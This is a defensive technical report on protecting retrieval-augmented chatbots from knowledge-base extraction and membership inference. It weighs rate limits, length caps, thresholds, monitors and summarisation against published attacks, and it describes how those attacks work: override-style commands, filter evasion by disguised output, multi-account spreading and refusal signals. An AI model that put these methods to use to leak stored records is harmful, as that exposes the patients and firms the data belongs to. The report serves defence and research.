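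Sherman and colleagues also found that a corrupted server could pose as an honest client that had connected to it and send queries that counted against that client's limit. They built a working demonstration but rated the risk as low because the attacker first has to get clients to connect to such a server. Version 1.1.0 fixes the flaw. The researchers also warned that an attacker could create tokens with the same identifier as an honest client's and misuse them until the operator revoked the honest client's token as well. The team replied that it would notice the duplicate when revoking. Any system that suspends accounts for heavy use needs a similar check, or an attacker can get other people suspended.

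### Rate limits for anonymous users

Auditing requires a record of who asked what, which is sensitive on a system that answers questions about health or legal trouble. Anonymous rate limiting lets a service enforce a limit without being able to tell which queries came from the same person.

Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, describe a fast version. The service checks a user's identity once, at registration, and the user receives a secret credential. Later requests go to an enclave, a protected part of the server's processor whose contents the operator cannot read. The user's device encrypts the credential together with the current time window and a counter, and the enclave turns them into a one-time identifier. Older schemes, on which STAR improves, compute the identifier as

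h = PRF(t, c ‖ s), with c < K

Here s is the user's secret, t is the time window, c is the counter and K is the limit. PRF is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret but are always the same for the same inputs. The service sees only h and refuses any value it has already seen in the current window. A user has only K counter values to choose from, so query K + 1 must repeat one of them. In the next window t changes, so all the identifiers change and the count starts again.

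The older schemes use cryptographic proofs that the counter is below K, which take the server a long time to check. STAR leaves the check to the enclave and handles about 13,900 requests per second on one processor core, so the limit would barely slow a language model's answers.

The security proof shows that N registrations can make at most K × N requests per window. Akama and colleagues assume that the identity check stops anyone from registering twice, so STAR does not solve the problem of many accounts. It also makes the problem harder to detect afterwards, because the operator can no longer see that twenty users have coordinated their timing or that one user is working through the whole collection. A long window would help a little. With K at 3,000 and a window of a year, each registration would be limited to 3,000 requests a year, which users could make at any time.

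### Budgets for each document

All the limits so far count what a user does, so extra users multiply the allowance. A limit can instead count how often the system uses each document, no matter who asks. The theory comes from differential privacy. A randomised system satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two knowledge bases D and D′ that differ in one document, and any set S of possible answers,

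P(answer from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from D′ is in S)

When ε is small, the answers are almost equally likely with or without the document, so they reveal little about it. The privacy losses add up over queries. If each answer has an ε of 0.1 and the total budget is 10, the system can give only 100 answers across all its users, which is too few for a chatbot.

The budget lasts much longer if the system tracks it separately for each document. Each answer subtracts 0.1 only from the budgets of the documents that contribute to it, and the system stops using a document when its budget of 10 runs out. Each document can then contribute to 100 answers, and there is no fixed limit on the total number of queries. Top-k retrieval complicates this accounting because adding one document can push another out of the top k, so whether a document is used depends on the rest of the collection. A similarity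 threshold avoids this problem because each document passes or fails on its own score.

An attacker gains nothing from opening more accounts here. But a popular document's budget could run out on its first morning, and an attacker could use up budgets on purpose to keep genuine users from the documents. A fact that appears in 50 documents has 50 budgets. A total ε of 10 is also a weak theoretical guarantee, as e^10 is about 22,000.

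The noise also lowers answer quality. Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, tested a differentially private method that combines answers drawn from separate subsets of the documents. The method does not keep a budget per document, but the results give an idea of how much the noise lowers quality. The table shows F1 for answers to questions about European human rights cases, followed by the leakage in percent under a repeated-query attack.

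| Language model | No protection | ε = 20 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97.3 / 21.3 | 94.3 / 3.3 | 88.4 / 2.8 |
| Llama3-1B | 97.2 / 37.9 | 43.3 / 19.5 | 1.7 / 1.8 |

With Qwen, the method removed most of the leakage but lowered answer quality by three points. With the smaller Llama model, it ruined the answers, and at ε = 20 it still left about half of the leakage. An operator would have to test the method on their own model before relying on it.

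### What throttling costs genuine users

Cohen and colleagues expected a combination of limits, including rate limits, to have a negligible effect on usability if operators configure them correctly. That is plausible for most users, who ask a chatbot a handful of questions a day, but rate limits inconvenience the minority who depend on the system most.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 users. Ten are analysts who each ask 150 questions a day, while the other 990 average eight and never approach 100. A limit of 100 a day affects only 1% of users but refuses 500 of the firm's 9,420 daily questions, or about 5%. Giving the ten analysts a higher allowance by name would be better than raising everyone's limit to 150, which would let an attacker work 50% faster. The limit for everyone else could stay at 100, or drop to 50 if the logs show that nobody else needs more.

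Limits per IP address can harm legitimate users much more. If 300 hospital staff share one public IP address, a limit of 100 queries a day allows each of them, on average, one query every three days. The usual remedy is to ask users behind a busy address to log in, then count queries by account.

AI agents are a newer problem for rate limits because an agent may search many times for a single task. If it makes 20 searches per task, a limit of 100 searches a day allows five tasks. Its traffic also looks like an extraction attack because its queries are fast, on topic and varied, with few repeats. Slowing an agent down can increase traffic if it retries after each refusal, so the refusal message should include how long to wait.

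Counting tasks instead of searches would keep the agent's user from reaching the limit so quickly, but an attacker could then ask the agent for a thorough survey of a subject and have 20 searches count as one. A compromise is to count searches, give agents a larger allowance tied to a verified customer, and let the agent reuse passages it has already fetched without using up that allowance. Reuse reveals nothing new, since that customer has already received the text.

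## What do caps on input length, retrieved passages and answer length prevent?

Most extraction queries combine text that steers the search with a command to reveal the results, and an input length cap limits their combined length. Because both parts are embedded together, a long command makes the embeddings of different queries more similar. Without a cap, an attacker can offset this effect by adding more search text.

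### Why the command and the search text compete

A simplified model shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose a query's embedding is the average of its tokens' vectors, and the command makes up a share w of the tokens. Suppose also that the command and the various search texts have nothing in common, so their average vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Two queries with the same command but different search texts then have a similarity score of

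cos = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

The table shows this score for an attacker who uses the whole allowance. A higher score means the two queries retrieve the same passages more often.

| Length of command | Cap of 60 tokens | Cap of 120 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 15 tokens | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 30 tokens | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 45 tokens | 0.90 | 0.26 |

In this model, a cap of 60 tokens makes a 45-token command nearly useless for finding new passages but has almost no effect on a five-token command. Real embedding models do more than average their tokens, so these exact figures are unlikely to hold for them.

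A fixed command in a query shifts the query's embedding, but an attacker who can run the embedding model can correct for this. Cohen and colleagues do so in DGEA by adjusting only the text after the command. A tight cap on input length leaves fewer tokens to adjust.

### Evidence from commands of different lengths

Zeng and colleagues tried their bulk attack with no command and with four different commands, the longest of which had 11 words. They limited the search text to 15 tokens so that it would not interfere with the command. The attack could again retrieve at most 500 distinct passages.

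| Words in the command | Medical: passages retrieved | Medical: close matches leaked | Enron: passages retrieved | Enron: close matches leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 442 | 12 | 482 | 68 |
| 1 | 434 | 19 | 486 | 67 |
| 2 | 392 | 18 | 484 | 70 |
| 5 | 332 | 108 | 476 | 110 |
| 11 | 266 | 46 | 439 | 53 |

On the medical dialogues, the longest command reduced the number of distinct passages by 40% compared with no command. On the Enron emails, it reduced the number by only 9%, so the effect depends heavily on the collection.

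The longest command also extracted less than the five-word one, but length may not be the reason. It told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, and Qi and colleagues found that commands of this type succeeded least often of the four types they compared, because they often triggered the model's safety training. Detailed multi-step instructions succeeded most often in their benchmark, followed by role-play jailbreaks and then plain requests to repeat the passages. A cap could block the two most successful types, which tend to be long, but a plain request would still fit, and Qi and colleagues describe such requests as generally effective.

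Di Maio and colleagues also warn that a longer command may shift the query's embedding and make the attack less effective. Their four commands had between 24 and 38 words. The attack used the first command with every query and tried the others only when no passages came back. In 300 queries against each of three systems, the first command failed 2, 142 and 99 times. The other commands then succeeded on both of those queries on the first system, 5 of the 142 on the second and 64 of the 99 on the third. These counts are weak evidence about the effect of length, because the later commands were tried only on queries where the earlier ones had failed.

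An experiment by Yao and colleagues also suggests that commands interfere with retrieval. RAG-Thief, which adds an explicit command to its queries, covered an average of 15% of four collections when the system searched with the original query. When a language model first rewrote each query to clarify its intent, average coverage rose to 58%. Yao and colleagues think that the rewriting removed the command. It may also have reduced refusals, which count as no coverage. An operator who rewrites queries to help genuine users could therefore undo some of a length cap's protection. But coverage here counts the passages retrieved for answered queries, and a model that never receives the command is less likely to copy those passages into its answer.

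An input cap should work best against attacks whose queries are as long as documents. RAG-Thief writes several continuations of a passage it has already extracted and joins them into one query. Di Maio and colleagues found that this made its queries substantially longer than their own. SECRET's blended queries are also long. An attacker could shorten the queries in both attacks, but the shorter queries would probably target neighbouring documents less precisely.

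On-topic attacks such as IKEA have no command to squeeze, and their questions are about as short as a user's.

### What a direct test would measure

All of this evidence is indirect, because these experiments changed the command and left the system's own input limit alone.

A direct test would run the same attacks against one system with no cap and with caps of, for example, 25, 50, 100 and 200 tokens. The attacker would have to search for new commands at each cap, because otherwise the test would show only whether commands written for an uncapped system still fit. This search may not take long. He et al. used a language model to improve a command step by step, which took fewer than 16 queries to the target system on average. The resulting commands were structurally simple and resembled ordinary task instructions. He et al. did not try to make them short, but a length limit would be easy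 to add to the search.

The test should count retrieved and leaked passages separately, since a cap could reduce either. It should also compare commands of the same length but different wording, which would show whether length or wording explains the results of Zeng and colleagues. It should measure what share of genuine questions each cap rejects.

### Setting an input cap

Operators can cap input length in characters or tokens. Characters are easier to explain to users, and a web form can show how many are left. But the same character cap allows more content in some languages than in others. In English, 500 characters hold roughly 80 to 100 words, while 500 Chinese characters can hold a long, detailed set of instructions. A token cap is closer to what the model processes and what the operator pays for, but it can allow less content in languages that the model's tokeniser splits into many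 small pieces.

The input length cap should also be no larger than the embedding model's own limit. The model that Zeng and colleagues mainly used, bge-large-en-v1.5, processes at most 512 tokens, and search software often drops the rest without warning. If the language model still receives the full query, an attacker can put a command in the dropped text without affecting which passages the search retrieves.

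A system can reject or truncate a query that is too long. Rejection is better for users, who see a message and can shorten the query. Truncation may remove the question itself, because people often paste an email first and put their question underneath. Truncation is also an unreliable defence, since an attacker can put the important part first.

Conversations leave a bigger gap, because most chatbots send earlier messages to the language model along with the latest one. A user can therefore spread a long request over several messages that each stay under the cap. If the system searches with only the latest message, a command in an earlier message also no longer interferes with the search. The operator can close the gap by capping the total text a user contributes to a conversation or by dropping older messages, but either measure can make the chatbot lose track of a long but genuine conversation.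 Attached files need the same treatment, because a command in an attachment doesn't interfere with the search either if the system leaves attachments out of it.

Query length is a poor way to tell attackers from users. The most productive queries in Zeng and colleagues' table had at most 15 tokens of search text and a five-word command, or about 20 tokens in all. A cap low enough to block them would also block one of the patient messages in the medical collection, which is 56 words long.

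How much the caps hinder legitimate use depends on how people use the system, and the operator can measure this from the logs. Suppose the firm with the travel rules measures 1,000 logged questions and gets the results below, which are invented.

| Input cap | Genuine questions over the cap (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 380 |
| 50 tokens | 90 |
| 100 tokens | 35 |
| 200 tokens | 12 |
| 500 tokens | 3 |

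A cap of 200 tokens would affect 1.2% of questions, mostly ones with a pasted itinerary or email, and would block the longest jailbreaks and many document-length queries. Lowering the cap to 20 tokens to stop short commands would reject 38% of questions and still admit on-topic ones. A medical or legal service would need a much looser cap than 200 tokens, because its users often have to describe their situation before asking a question.

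### How much text one answer can reveal

Caps on the output side have a firmer basis, because they set a maximum that no wording of the query can change. If the system retrieves k passages of at most L tokens each and the answer can have at most C tokens, then

verbatim leakage per answer ≤ min(k × L, C)

At OpenAI's default settings (k = 10, L = 800), an answer cap of 1,000 tokens reduces the maximum leak from 8,000 tokens to one and a quarter passages. A cap of 10,000 tokens has no effect because it exceeds that maximum. The 8,000 tokens can include repeated text, since neighbouring passages overlap by 400 tokens. Ten consecutive passages from one document contain only 800 + 9 × 400 = 4,400 distinct tokens.

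For a whole knowledge base of N passages that do not overlap, the bound gives a minimum number of queries:

queries ≥ (N × L) / min(k × L, C)

If a system retrieves five passages per query (k = 5) and has no answer cap, an attacker needs at least 2,000 queries to copy 10,000 passages of 800 tokens each verbatim. Capping answers at 1,000 tokens raises the minimum to 8,000 queries, and capping them at 500 tokens raises it to 16,000. The attacker can still extract every passage by asking for the rest of it in later queries.

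The system has to enforce the cap by stopping the model after C tokens. An instruction to keep answers short is easier on users, because the model can finish its sentences, but an attacker may be able to override it. Many operators will want both an instruction that produces answers of perhaps 200 tokens and a hard stop at around 600, which genuine users rarely reach. If a model reasons before answering, the hidden reasoning may count towards the same limit, so a low limit can leave a user with an empty answer.

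An answer cap also reduces how much text an attacker can extract per answer with one method of evading filters. He et al. tested a filter that compares each answer with the retrieved passages, and got past it by having the model disguise its output with extra characters. Disguised text takes more tokens, so fewer passages fit into a capped answer.

The bound covers verbatim copying only. A paraphrase can state the main facts of an 800-token passage in 100 tokens, and ten phone numbers fit into almost any answer. The amount of information an attacker can get per token also depends on how the operator stores the data. Qi and colleagues compared whole records, fixed-length pieces of text, and short triplets that each state one relationship between two things. Attacks recovered the least from fixed-length pieces. They recovered a much larger share of the sensitive information per token from triplets,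 so the same answer cap protects a collection of triplets less well.

In the closest experiments to a cap on answer length, Zeng and colleagues shortened the retrieved passages instead. A second model reduced each passage to the parts relevant to the query before the main model received it. In the bulk attack on the medical dialogues, close matches fell from 113 to 52, and to 44 when the second model could also reword the text. Phone numbers and addresses are short enough to survive a summary, so in the targeted attack on the emails, the number of personal details fell only from 12 to 11 without rewording and stayed at 12 with it.

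He et al. found that summarising the passages completely stopped SECRET from extracting text verbatim, but the extracted text still had a similarity in meaning of 0.911 to the originals. Summarising also made answers to genuine users' questions worse. A language model rated the answers based on summaries better in only 19.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. A cap on the final answer should do less damage, because the model could still use the full passages to write it.

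### Retrieving fewer passages

The other term in the bound is k, the number of passages per query. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues varied it from one to four on the Enron emails, with 250 queries per attack. These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo:

| Passages per query | Bulk: passages retrieved | Bulk: verbatim excerpts | Bulk: close matches | Targeted: items obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | 118 | 121 | 200 |
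| 2 | 475 | 123 | 213 | 224 |
| 4 | 921 | 101 | 240 | 147 |

Reducing the number of retrieved passages from four to one cut retrieval by 74% and close matches by half, but it yielded slightly more verbatim excerpts and many more personal details, such as phone numbers. A model can apparently repeat a short email more reliably when it receives only that email than when it receives four.

Later models can copy out much more text at once, so the number of passages they receive matters more. He and colleagues tested SECRET with k between 5 and 20 and concluded that a smaller k does not essentially reduce the threat, because the attack still extracted about 30% of the documents at every setting. That conclusion depends on how they measured success. They counted the documents extracted after N/k queries, the theoretical minimum for copying everything, and this number grows as k shrinks. With 1,000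 documents, the comparison looks like this:

| Passages per query | Queries the attacker gets | Documents extracted | Documents per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | about 300 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 100 | about 300 | 3 |
| 20 | 50 | about 300 | 6 |

In each row the retriever returns 1,000 passages in total, including repeats. The random estimate gives the same coverage in each row too:

1 − (1 − k/N)^(N/k) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

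A constant 30% therefore means that the attack wasted about the same share of the returned passages at every k, so an attacker with k = 5 needed four times as many queries as one with k = 20.

A smaller k does help if the operator limits the total number of queries. With 50 queries, an attacker would extract about 300 documents at k = 20. At k = 5, the retriever can return at most 250 passages, and a steady rate of 1.5 new documents per query would give the attacker 75. The true figure is probably between 75 and 250, because attacks tend to find new documents faster at the start. He and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller k forces the attacker to use more queries, and describe the choice as a trade-off with accuracy.

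Yao and colleagues held the number of queries fixed, which is closer to what a query limit does. After 1,000 queries against the COVID-19 research collection, RAGCrawler had covered roughly 28% of the documents with k = 5, 49% with k = 10 and more than 60% with k = 20. Halving k from 10 to 5 removed over two-fifths of the coverage, while halving it from 20 to 10 removed about a fifth, because the attack had already retrieved many of the extra passages at k = 20. Coverage counts what the retriever returned, so with a tight answer cap the attacker might gain less from a large k than these figures suggest.

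### What a small k costs users

With a small k, the passage that answers a question may rank too low to reach the model. On real Bing questions, Raelijohn and colleagues reported a mean reciprocal rank of 0.305 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which implies that a relevant passage ranked first for at most 30.5% of the questions. A system with k = 1 would therefore have withheld every passage marked as relevant for at least 69.5% of them. The real loss would be smaller, because the people who judged the passages did not check all of them, and some unmarked ones probably also answer the question.

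The firm with the travel rules can measure how often a lower k would lose the right passage, using the 200 labelled questions it used to set its similarity threshold. Suppose the right passage is in the top ten for 191 questions, the top five for 188 and the top three for 176. Reducing k from 10 to 5 then loses the right passage for 1.5% of the questions, and reducing it to 3 loses it for 7.5%. The loss will be greater for questions that need several passages. A request to compare the hotel limits in six cities may need six passages, and with k = 3 the model would cover only three cities or guess the limits for the other three.

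A reranker can make a small k less likely to leave out relevant passages, because the system can start from a larger set of candidates and pass only the best few to the language model. The system that Wang and colleagues attacked with IKEA reranked 16 candidates and passed on four. Only those four can leak, so k in the bound is 4. The operator could also start with three passages and let the language model request more when it cannot answer. An attacker could trigger those extra searches too, so they should count towards the user's query limit.

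Shortening the passages also reduces k × L, and may suit simple questions better than removing whole passages. But it can put a rule and its exception in different passages, and the user may then get only the rule.

### What the answer length itself gives away

An answer limit can also help an attacker if users can change it. *BudgetLeak* (2025) describes a membership inference attack that varies how much text the system may generate and uses the changes in answer quality to judge whether a document is in the knowledge base. This may work because a system that has retrieved the document can fill extra space with accurate details, while a system without it can add only general statements. One version, BudgetLeak-Z, needs no knowledge of the system's internals and no sample of similar documents.

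The attacker needs to control the length limit. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups BudgetLeak-Z with attacks that need more than ordinary access, and reports that it takes 14 queries per document. Developers who call a model through an API can often set the maximum number of output tokens, while users of a public chat page usually can't. A retrieval service can avoid the problem by fixing the limit on its server. A user could still ask in the prompt for answers of different lengths, which might give a weaker version of the same signal.

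Length caps affect other membership attacks differently. In one that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the attacker sends the system a document with some words masked and asks it to fill the gaps. The query is about as long as the document, so an input cap can block it or force the attacker to use an excerpt.

In MEntA, the attack by Nguyen and colleagues, the attacker asks five broad questions per document, splits the answers into single claims and checks how many follow from the document. Its best AUC, the probability that a document in the knowledge base scores higher than one outside it, was 0.991. The questions are short enough for most input caps, but a tight answer cap would leave fewer claims to check, so the attacker would probably need more questions. An answer cap would not affect the attack by Naseh and colleagues, because its questions need only a "yes", "no" or "I don't know"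 in reply.

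## How well do the limits work together, and what still gets through?

Cohen and colleagues recommend combining throttling, a similarity threshold, an input size limit and automatic filters for risky inputs and outputs. They say this combination gives "medium system security and excellent system usability" if the operator configures the limits correctly.

They based this claim, like their ratings of the single limits, on argument rather than tests. Their attack in the same paper recovered between 80% and 99.8% of a medical chatbot's documents, but that chatbot had none of the recommended limits. A worked example shows where the claim holds.

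### Three visitors to one system

Suppose a company answers pharmacists' questions from a knowledge base of 10,000 passages, each 800 tokens long. The company and its figures are invented.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | 0.40 |
| Passages per query | at most 5 |
| Rate limit per account | 100 queries a day, 3,000 a year |
| Input cap | 200 tokens |
| Answer cap | 600 tokens |

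At this threshold, 5% of genuine questions retrieve nothing, compared with 95% of off-topic probes and 3% of on-topic ones.

A bulk scraper with one account sends random web text and a command to repeat the passages. The account can send 3,000 queries in a year, but only 150 of them retrieve anything. Those 150 return at most 750 passages, or 7.5% of the collection. The answer cap then limits the output to 150 × 600 = 90,000 tokens, about 1.1% of the 8 million tokens in the knowledge base. Without the threshold and the answer cap, the random estimate for 3,000 queries is 78% of the collection.

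An on-topic attacker with twenty accounts can send 2,000 queries a day. If four passages pass the threshold for a typical question, the random estimate for copying half of the collection is about 1,730 queries. Most published attacks needed two to seven times the random estimate, which would take this attacker about two to six days. Copying half of the text word for word would take at least 4,000,000 / 600 = 6,667 queries, or 3.3 days. A single account could not send that many queries in a year, but twenty accounts at $20 each cost only $400.

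A pharmacist pastes in a patient's email of 260 tokens and asks whether "the new tablets" are safe with "the others". The system rejects the message as too long. The pharmacist cuts it to 140 tokens, but most of what remains is about the patient's holiday, so the closest passage scores 0.37, below the similarity threshold, and the system returns nothing. On the third attempt, the pharmacist names the two medicines and gets an answer.

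If 1.2% of genuine questions are too long and 5% of the others retrieve nothing, about 6% fail at the first attempt. That may be acceptable on a shopping site, but it is hardly excellent usability in a pharmacy. Rewriting vague questions before the search would reduce the failures. "Medium" security covers two very different results, since the scraper gets about 1% of the text in a year and the on-topic attacker gets half the collection in a week.

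### Using one limit to adjust another

The system can tighten the rate limit for accounts whose queries often retrieve nothing. Suppose it pauses an account when at least eight of its last 20 queries have retrieved nothing. The scraper will usually be paused within nine queries. A genuine user whose queries retrieve nothing 5% of the time has about a 3 in a million chance of eight or more such queries in 20.

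For a user who writes vaguely and whose questions fail 20% of the time, though, the chance is about 3%. Failures also come in runs, because people who ask about something the documents do not cover often try several wordings. A short pause with advice on phrasing is therefore better than a suspension. The count does not stop the on-topic attacker, whose queries fail less often than a pharmacist's.

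The system could also return less text per query to accounts that send more queries. If it returns five passages for each of an account's first 20 queries in a day and two for each query after that, an account that sends 100 queries gets at most 260 passages instead of 500. Most users would not notice. An attacker could respond by using more accounts and sending only 20 queries a day from each.

### Why judging each query alone misses a patient attacker

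A question about one drug's side effects is innocent, but several thousand such questions, each about a different drug, can amount to a copy of the catalogue. A filter that judges each query separately cannot detect this. A monitor can instead add up weak evidence over an account's history:

evidence = Σ log( P(observation | attacker) / P(observation | genuine user) )

Results from Nguyen and colleagues give an idea of how long this takes. They tested a language model as a detector on MEntA, their membership inference attack with five questions per document. On a medical collection, NFCorpus, the detector flagged 6.1% of the attack's queries and 3.3% of genuine ones. One flag means little when the two rates are so close. If p₁ is the flag rate for attackers and p₀ the rate for genuine users, each attack query adds on average

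p₁ log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) ≈ 0.0099

to the evidence, using natural logarithms. Raising the odds of an attack a hundredfold requires log(100) ≈ 4.6, or about 470 queries. If an extraction attack had similar flag rates, a monitor could identify it long before it had sent 5,000 queries. But an attacker with twenty accounts would send only about 24 of those 470 queries from each, so the monitor has to add up the evidence across linked accounts.

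Counting each user's flags works only if the detector flags attack queries at least slightly more often than genuine ones. On TREC-COVID, a collection of COVID-19 research, it flagged 5.8% of the attack's queries and 7.6% of genuine ones, so counting flags would have singled out genuine users instead of the attacker.

Monitors can also look at which passages an account retrieves. Someone extracting a collection needs new passages, while someone using membership inference to test for one document keeps returning to it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest asking for stronger authentication, or temporarily refusing to answer, when the same document comes up repeatedly in a short time. The system could also switch to shorter, more abstract answers. They present this as a direction for future work, not a complete solution. Genuine users also return to a document when they ask follow-up questions, and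 an attacker can spread five questions over five days.

### A single record

Suppose an employee asks a hospital's chatbot why a named colleague was in hospital last month. The question is short, so it fits under the input cap. It closely matches the colleague's record, so it passes the similarity threshold. One query is far below any rate limit, and the answer may need only ten words.

The limits restrict how much text a person can collect, but in this case the harm comes from one sentence. Tightening them does not help, because a doctor with a good reason to ask would send the same question. Monitoring is also unlikely to detect the employee's misuse unless it happens repeatedly.

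### Membership inference with five questions

Membership inference also needs few queries. Under a limit of 100 queries a day, the attack by Naseh and colleagues, which uses 30 questions per document, can test three documents a day, and MEntA can test 20.

The table compares the AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of the two attacks on systems running the language model Phi4-14B. The last column shows the share of stored documents that MEntA identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of absent documents as stored.

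| Collection | Naseh et al., 30 questions: AUC | Naseh et al., 5 questions: AUC | MEntA, 5 questions: AUC | Stored documents MEntA identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 0.992 | 0.756 | 0.989 | 78% |
| SciDocs | 0.995 | 0.915 | 0.991 | 91% |
| TREC-COVID | 0.968 | 0.816 | 0.893 | 71% |

The figures for 30 questions come from Naseh and colleagues' own experiment, which used a different retriever and query rewriting, so they are only roughly comparable with the other columns. The comparison suggests that MEntA's advantage is mainly that it needs fewer queries. On TREC-COVID, the older attack was more accurate when it had all 30 questions.

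A false alarm rate of 1% can still mislead an attacker who tests many documents. Suppose only ten of 1,000 candidates are in the knowledge base. At the NFCorpus rates, the attacker identifies about eight of them and wrongly picks out about ten others, so fewer than half of the positive results are right. An attacker who tests one patient's record, and has other reasons to suspect it is there, is less likely to be misled.

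Both attacks should pass a similarity threshold easily, because each question starts with a short summary of the target document. The attacks depend on retrieval. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the retrieved documents, MEntA's AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. But a threshold high enough to block questions written for one particular document would also block nearly all other users' questions.

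The reverse approach flags queries that match a single document unusually well. Nguyen and colleagues tested a detector of this kind, Mirabel, alongside the language-model detector. The table shows the share of queries each flagged.

| Collection | Language model: genuine | Language model: MEntA | Mirabel: genuine | Mirabel: MEntA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 3.3% | 6.1% | 59.6% | 73.8% |
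| SciDocs | 15.1% | 26.3% | 88.1% | 99.1% |
| TREC-COVID | 7.6% | 5.8% | 51.8% | 45.4% |

Mirabel catches many attack queries only because it flags most queries of any kind. The genuine questions in these collections are about specific documents, as questions to a company's own system usually are, so they match one document very well, as attack queries do. Mirabel's developers had reported fewer false alarms on general-knowledge questions.

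### What a "nothing found" reply gives away

IKEA uses refusals to avoid wasting queries, and membership inference can use them as evidence that a document is missing. Naseh and colleagues noticed that systems often answered "I don't know" when the target document was absent. They argue that this is stronger evidence of absence than a wrong answer, and their score subtracts a penalty for each such reply. MEntA does the same:

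score = (1/n) × Σ ( supported(q) − refused(q) )

Here n is the number of questions. The term supported(q) is 1 if the answer to question q contains at least one claim that follows from the document, and 0 otherwise. The term refused(q) is 1 if the system declines to answer.

Suppose a system refuses a question written for a particular document 5% of the time when the document is present and 60% of the time when it is absent. One refusal then multiplies the odds that the document is absent by 12, and two independent refusals multiply them by 144.

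Nguyen and colleagues' results measure the real effect indirectly. In the formula, only a refusal can lower the score, so a document can score below zero only if refusals outnumber supported answers. On all three collections, most absent documents scored below zero and most stored ones scored above it, so refusals accounted for much of the separation between the two groups. But the experiment favoured this signal, because the researchers had instructed the target system to reply with exactly "I don't know" whenever the passages did not contain enough information. A system that hedges or guesses would give a weaker signal.

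A similarity threshold that returns a standard "nothing found" message recreates the conditions that favour MEntA. MEntA normally has to recognise refusals by comparing each sentence of an answer with seven ways of saying "I don't know", and a fixed message makes refusals trivial to recognise.

The operator could have the model answer from general knowledge instead. That would remove the penalty for absent documents, but stored documents would still produce supported claims, so part of the signal would remain. Naseh and colleagues consider this kind of defence promising in principle, but add that the operator hardly needs retrieval if the model can answer well without the documents. They also discuss the alternative of deliberately answering questions about stored documents wrongly, which would defeat the purpose of the system.

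For most operators, the benefit of a clear refusal probably outweighs the risk from what it reveals. The exception is a collection where even the presence of a document must stay secret, such as the records of a psychiatric clinic.

### Blocking suspicious queries

The filters that Cohen and colleagues add to the three limits work well against attacks that openly ask for the documents. Naseh and colleagues gave a language model examples of normal and suspicious queries and asked it to classify new ones. The model flagged 92.8% of queries in the style of Zeng and colleagues and 99.8% of those in the style of Cohen and colleagues, but only 1.2% of the questions from Naseh and colleagues' own attack. Lakera, a commercial filter, flagged 5.0% of the questions from that attack and 12.6% of genuine questions to a medical chatbot.

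Qi and colleagues found the same divide for extraction. A language model that screened queries for bad intent blocked most queries from five of the six attacks in their benchmark, but it failed against IKEA, whose questions contain no command. Combining query blocking with similarity thresholds therefore gives better protection against crude attacks but does little against on-topic ones, because both defences are weak against them.

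Stronger detectors can also block legitimate users. He et al. tested DataSentinel, which trains a language model to fail a simple check whenever the input contains a hidden instruction. It detected the prompts from their SECRET attack for two of four target models, but it also flagged 96.1% of long, harmless prompts written by experienced users.

### Instructions, summaries and rephrasing

The simplest defence after retrieval is to instruct the model not to reveal the documents. In Qi and colleagues' benchmark, this reduced copying for most attacks, with IKEA again the exception. It was much less effective against SECRET, which adjusts its wording to the target. In tests of four such instructions by He and colleagues, SECRET still extracted between 28.5% and 31.3% of the documents in 100 queries, compared with 28.6% without one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the instructions better, and extraction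 from it fell from 25.5% to 18.9%.

Asking the model to summarise the passages was the only defence in the benchmark that reduced what the answers revealed under all six attacks. Results for DGEA on the two non-English medical collections show how summarising differs from a threshold. The retrieval column gives the percentage of retrieved passages that were distinct, and the wording column gives the overlap in wording between answers and passages.

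| Collection | Defence | Retrieval | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | None | 51.0 | 53.4 |
| Chinese | Threshold | 29.0 | 52.8 |
| Chinese | Summary | 51.8 | 20.8 |
| Vietnamese | None | 39.5 | 99.0 |
| Vietnamese | Threshold | 19.5 | 100.0 |
| Vietnamese | Summary | 41.0 | 12.9 |

The threshold reduces only what the attack retrieves, and the summary reduces only the copying. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough index of the text that leaks. If an operator used both defences and their effects were independent, the index would fall by 78% for the Chinese collection and 94% for the Vietnamese one. This is only an estimate, because Qi and colleagues tested each defence separately and left combinations to future work. Using both would barely change how much wording IKEA copies, because its overlap was already below 2% without any defence.

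He and colleagues' test showed how much summaries cost in answer quality. It also covered rephrasing, and the table compares the two.

| Rewriting | Documents extracted in 100 queries | Similarity in meaning to the originals | Answers judged better than without rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 1.000 | 50.0% |
| Rephrased | 21.6% | 0.974 | 37.1% |
| Summarised | 0% | 0.911 | 19.6% |

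Rephrasing seems to offer too little protection to justify the loss in answer quality. It stopped a quarter of the verbatim extraction but left the meaning almost intact, and it made the answers noticeably worse. Summaries make sense when the exact wording needs protecting, as with copyrighted text, but they do less for medical facts, which remain sensitive in any wording.

### Do thresholds and summaries work against each other?

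Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAGFort* that operators cannot easily combine a distance threshold with summarisation. In their account, an attacker extracts detail within a topic and also moves from one topic to the next. A distance threshold hinders movement between topics by restricting each answer to a few closely related passages. A summary hides detail within a topic, but they say it does this best when it merges many passages, and the threshold leaves it only a few.

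A strict similarity threshold conflicts with summarisation when it leaves only one passage, since the summary then has nothing to merge it with. In the version that Zeng and colleagues tested, however, a second model shortened each passage separately, which works with any number of passages. A moderate threshold may also leave several passages to merge. The results from Qi and colleagues suggest that the two defences mostly act on different steps.

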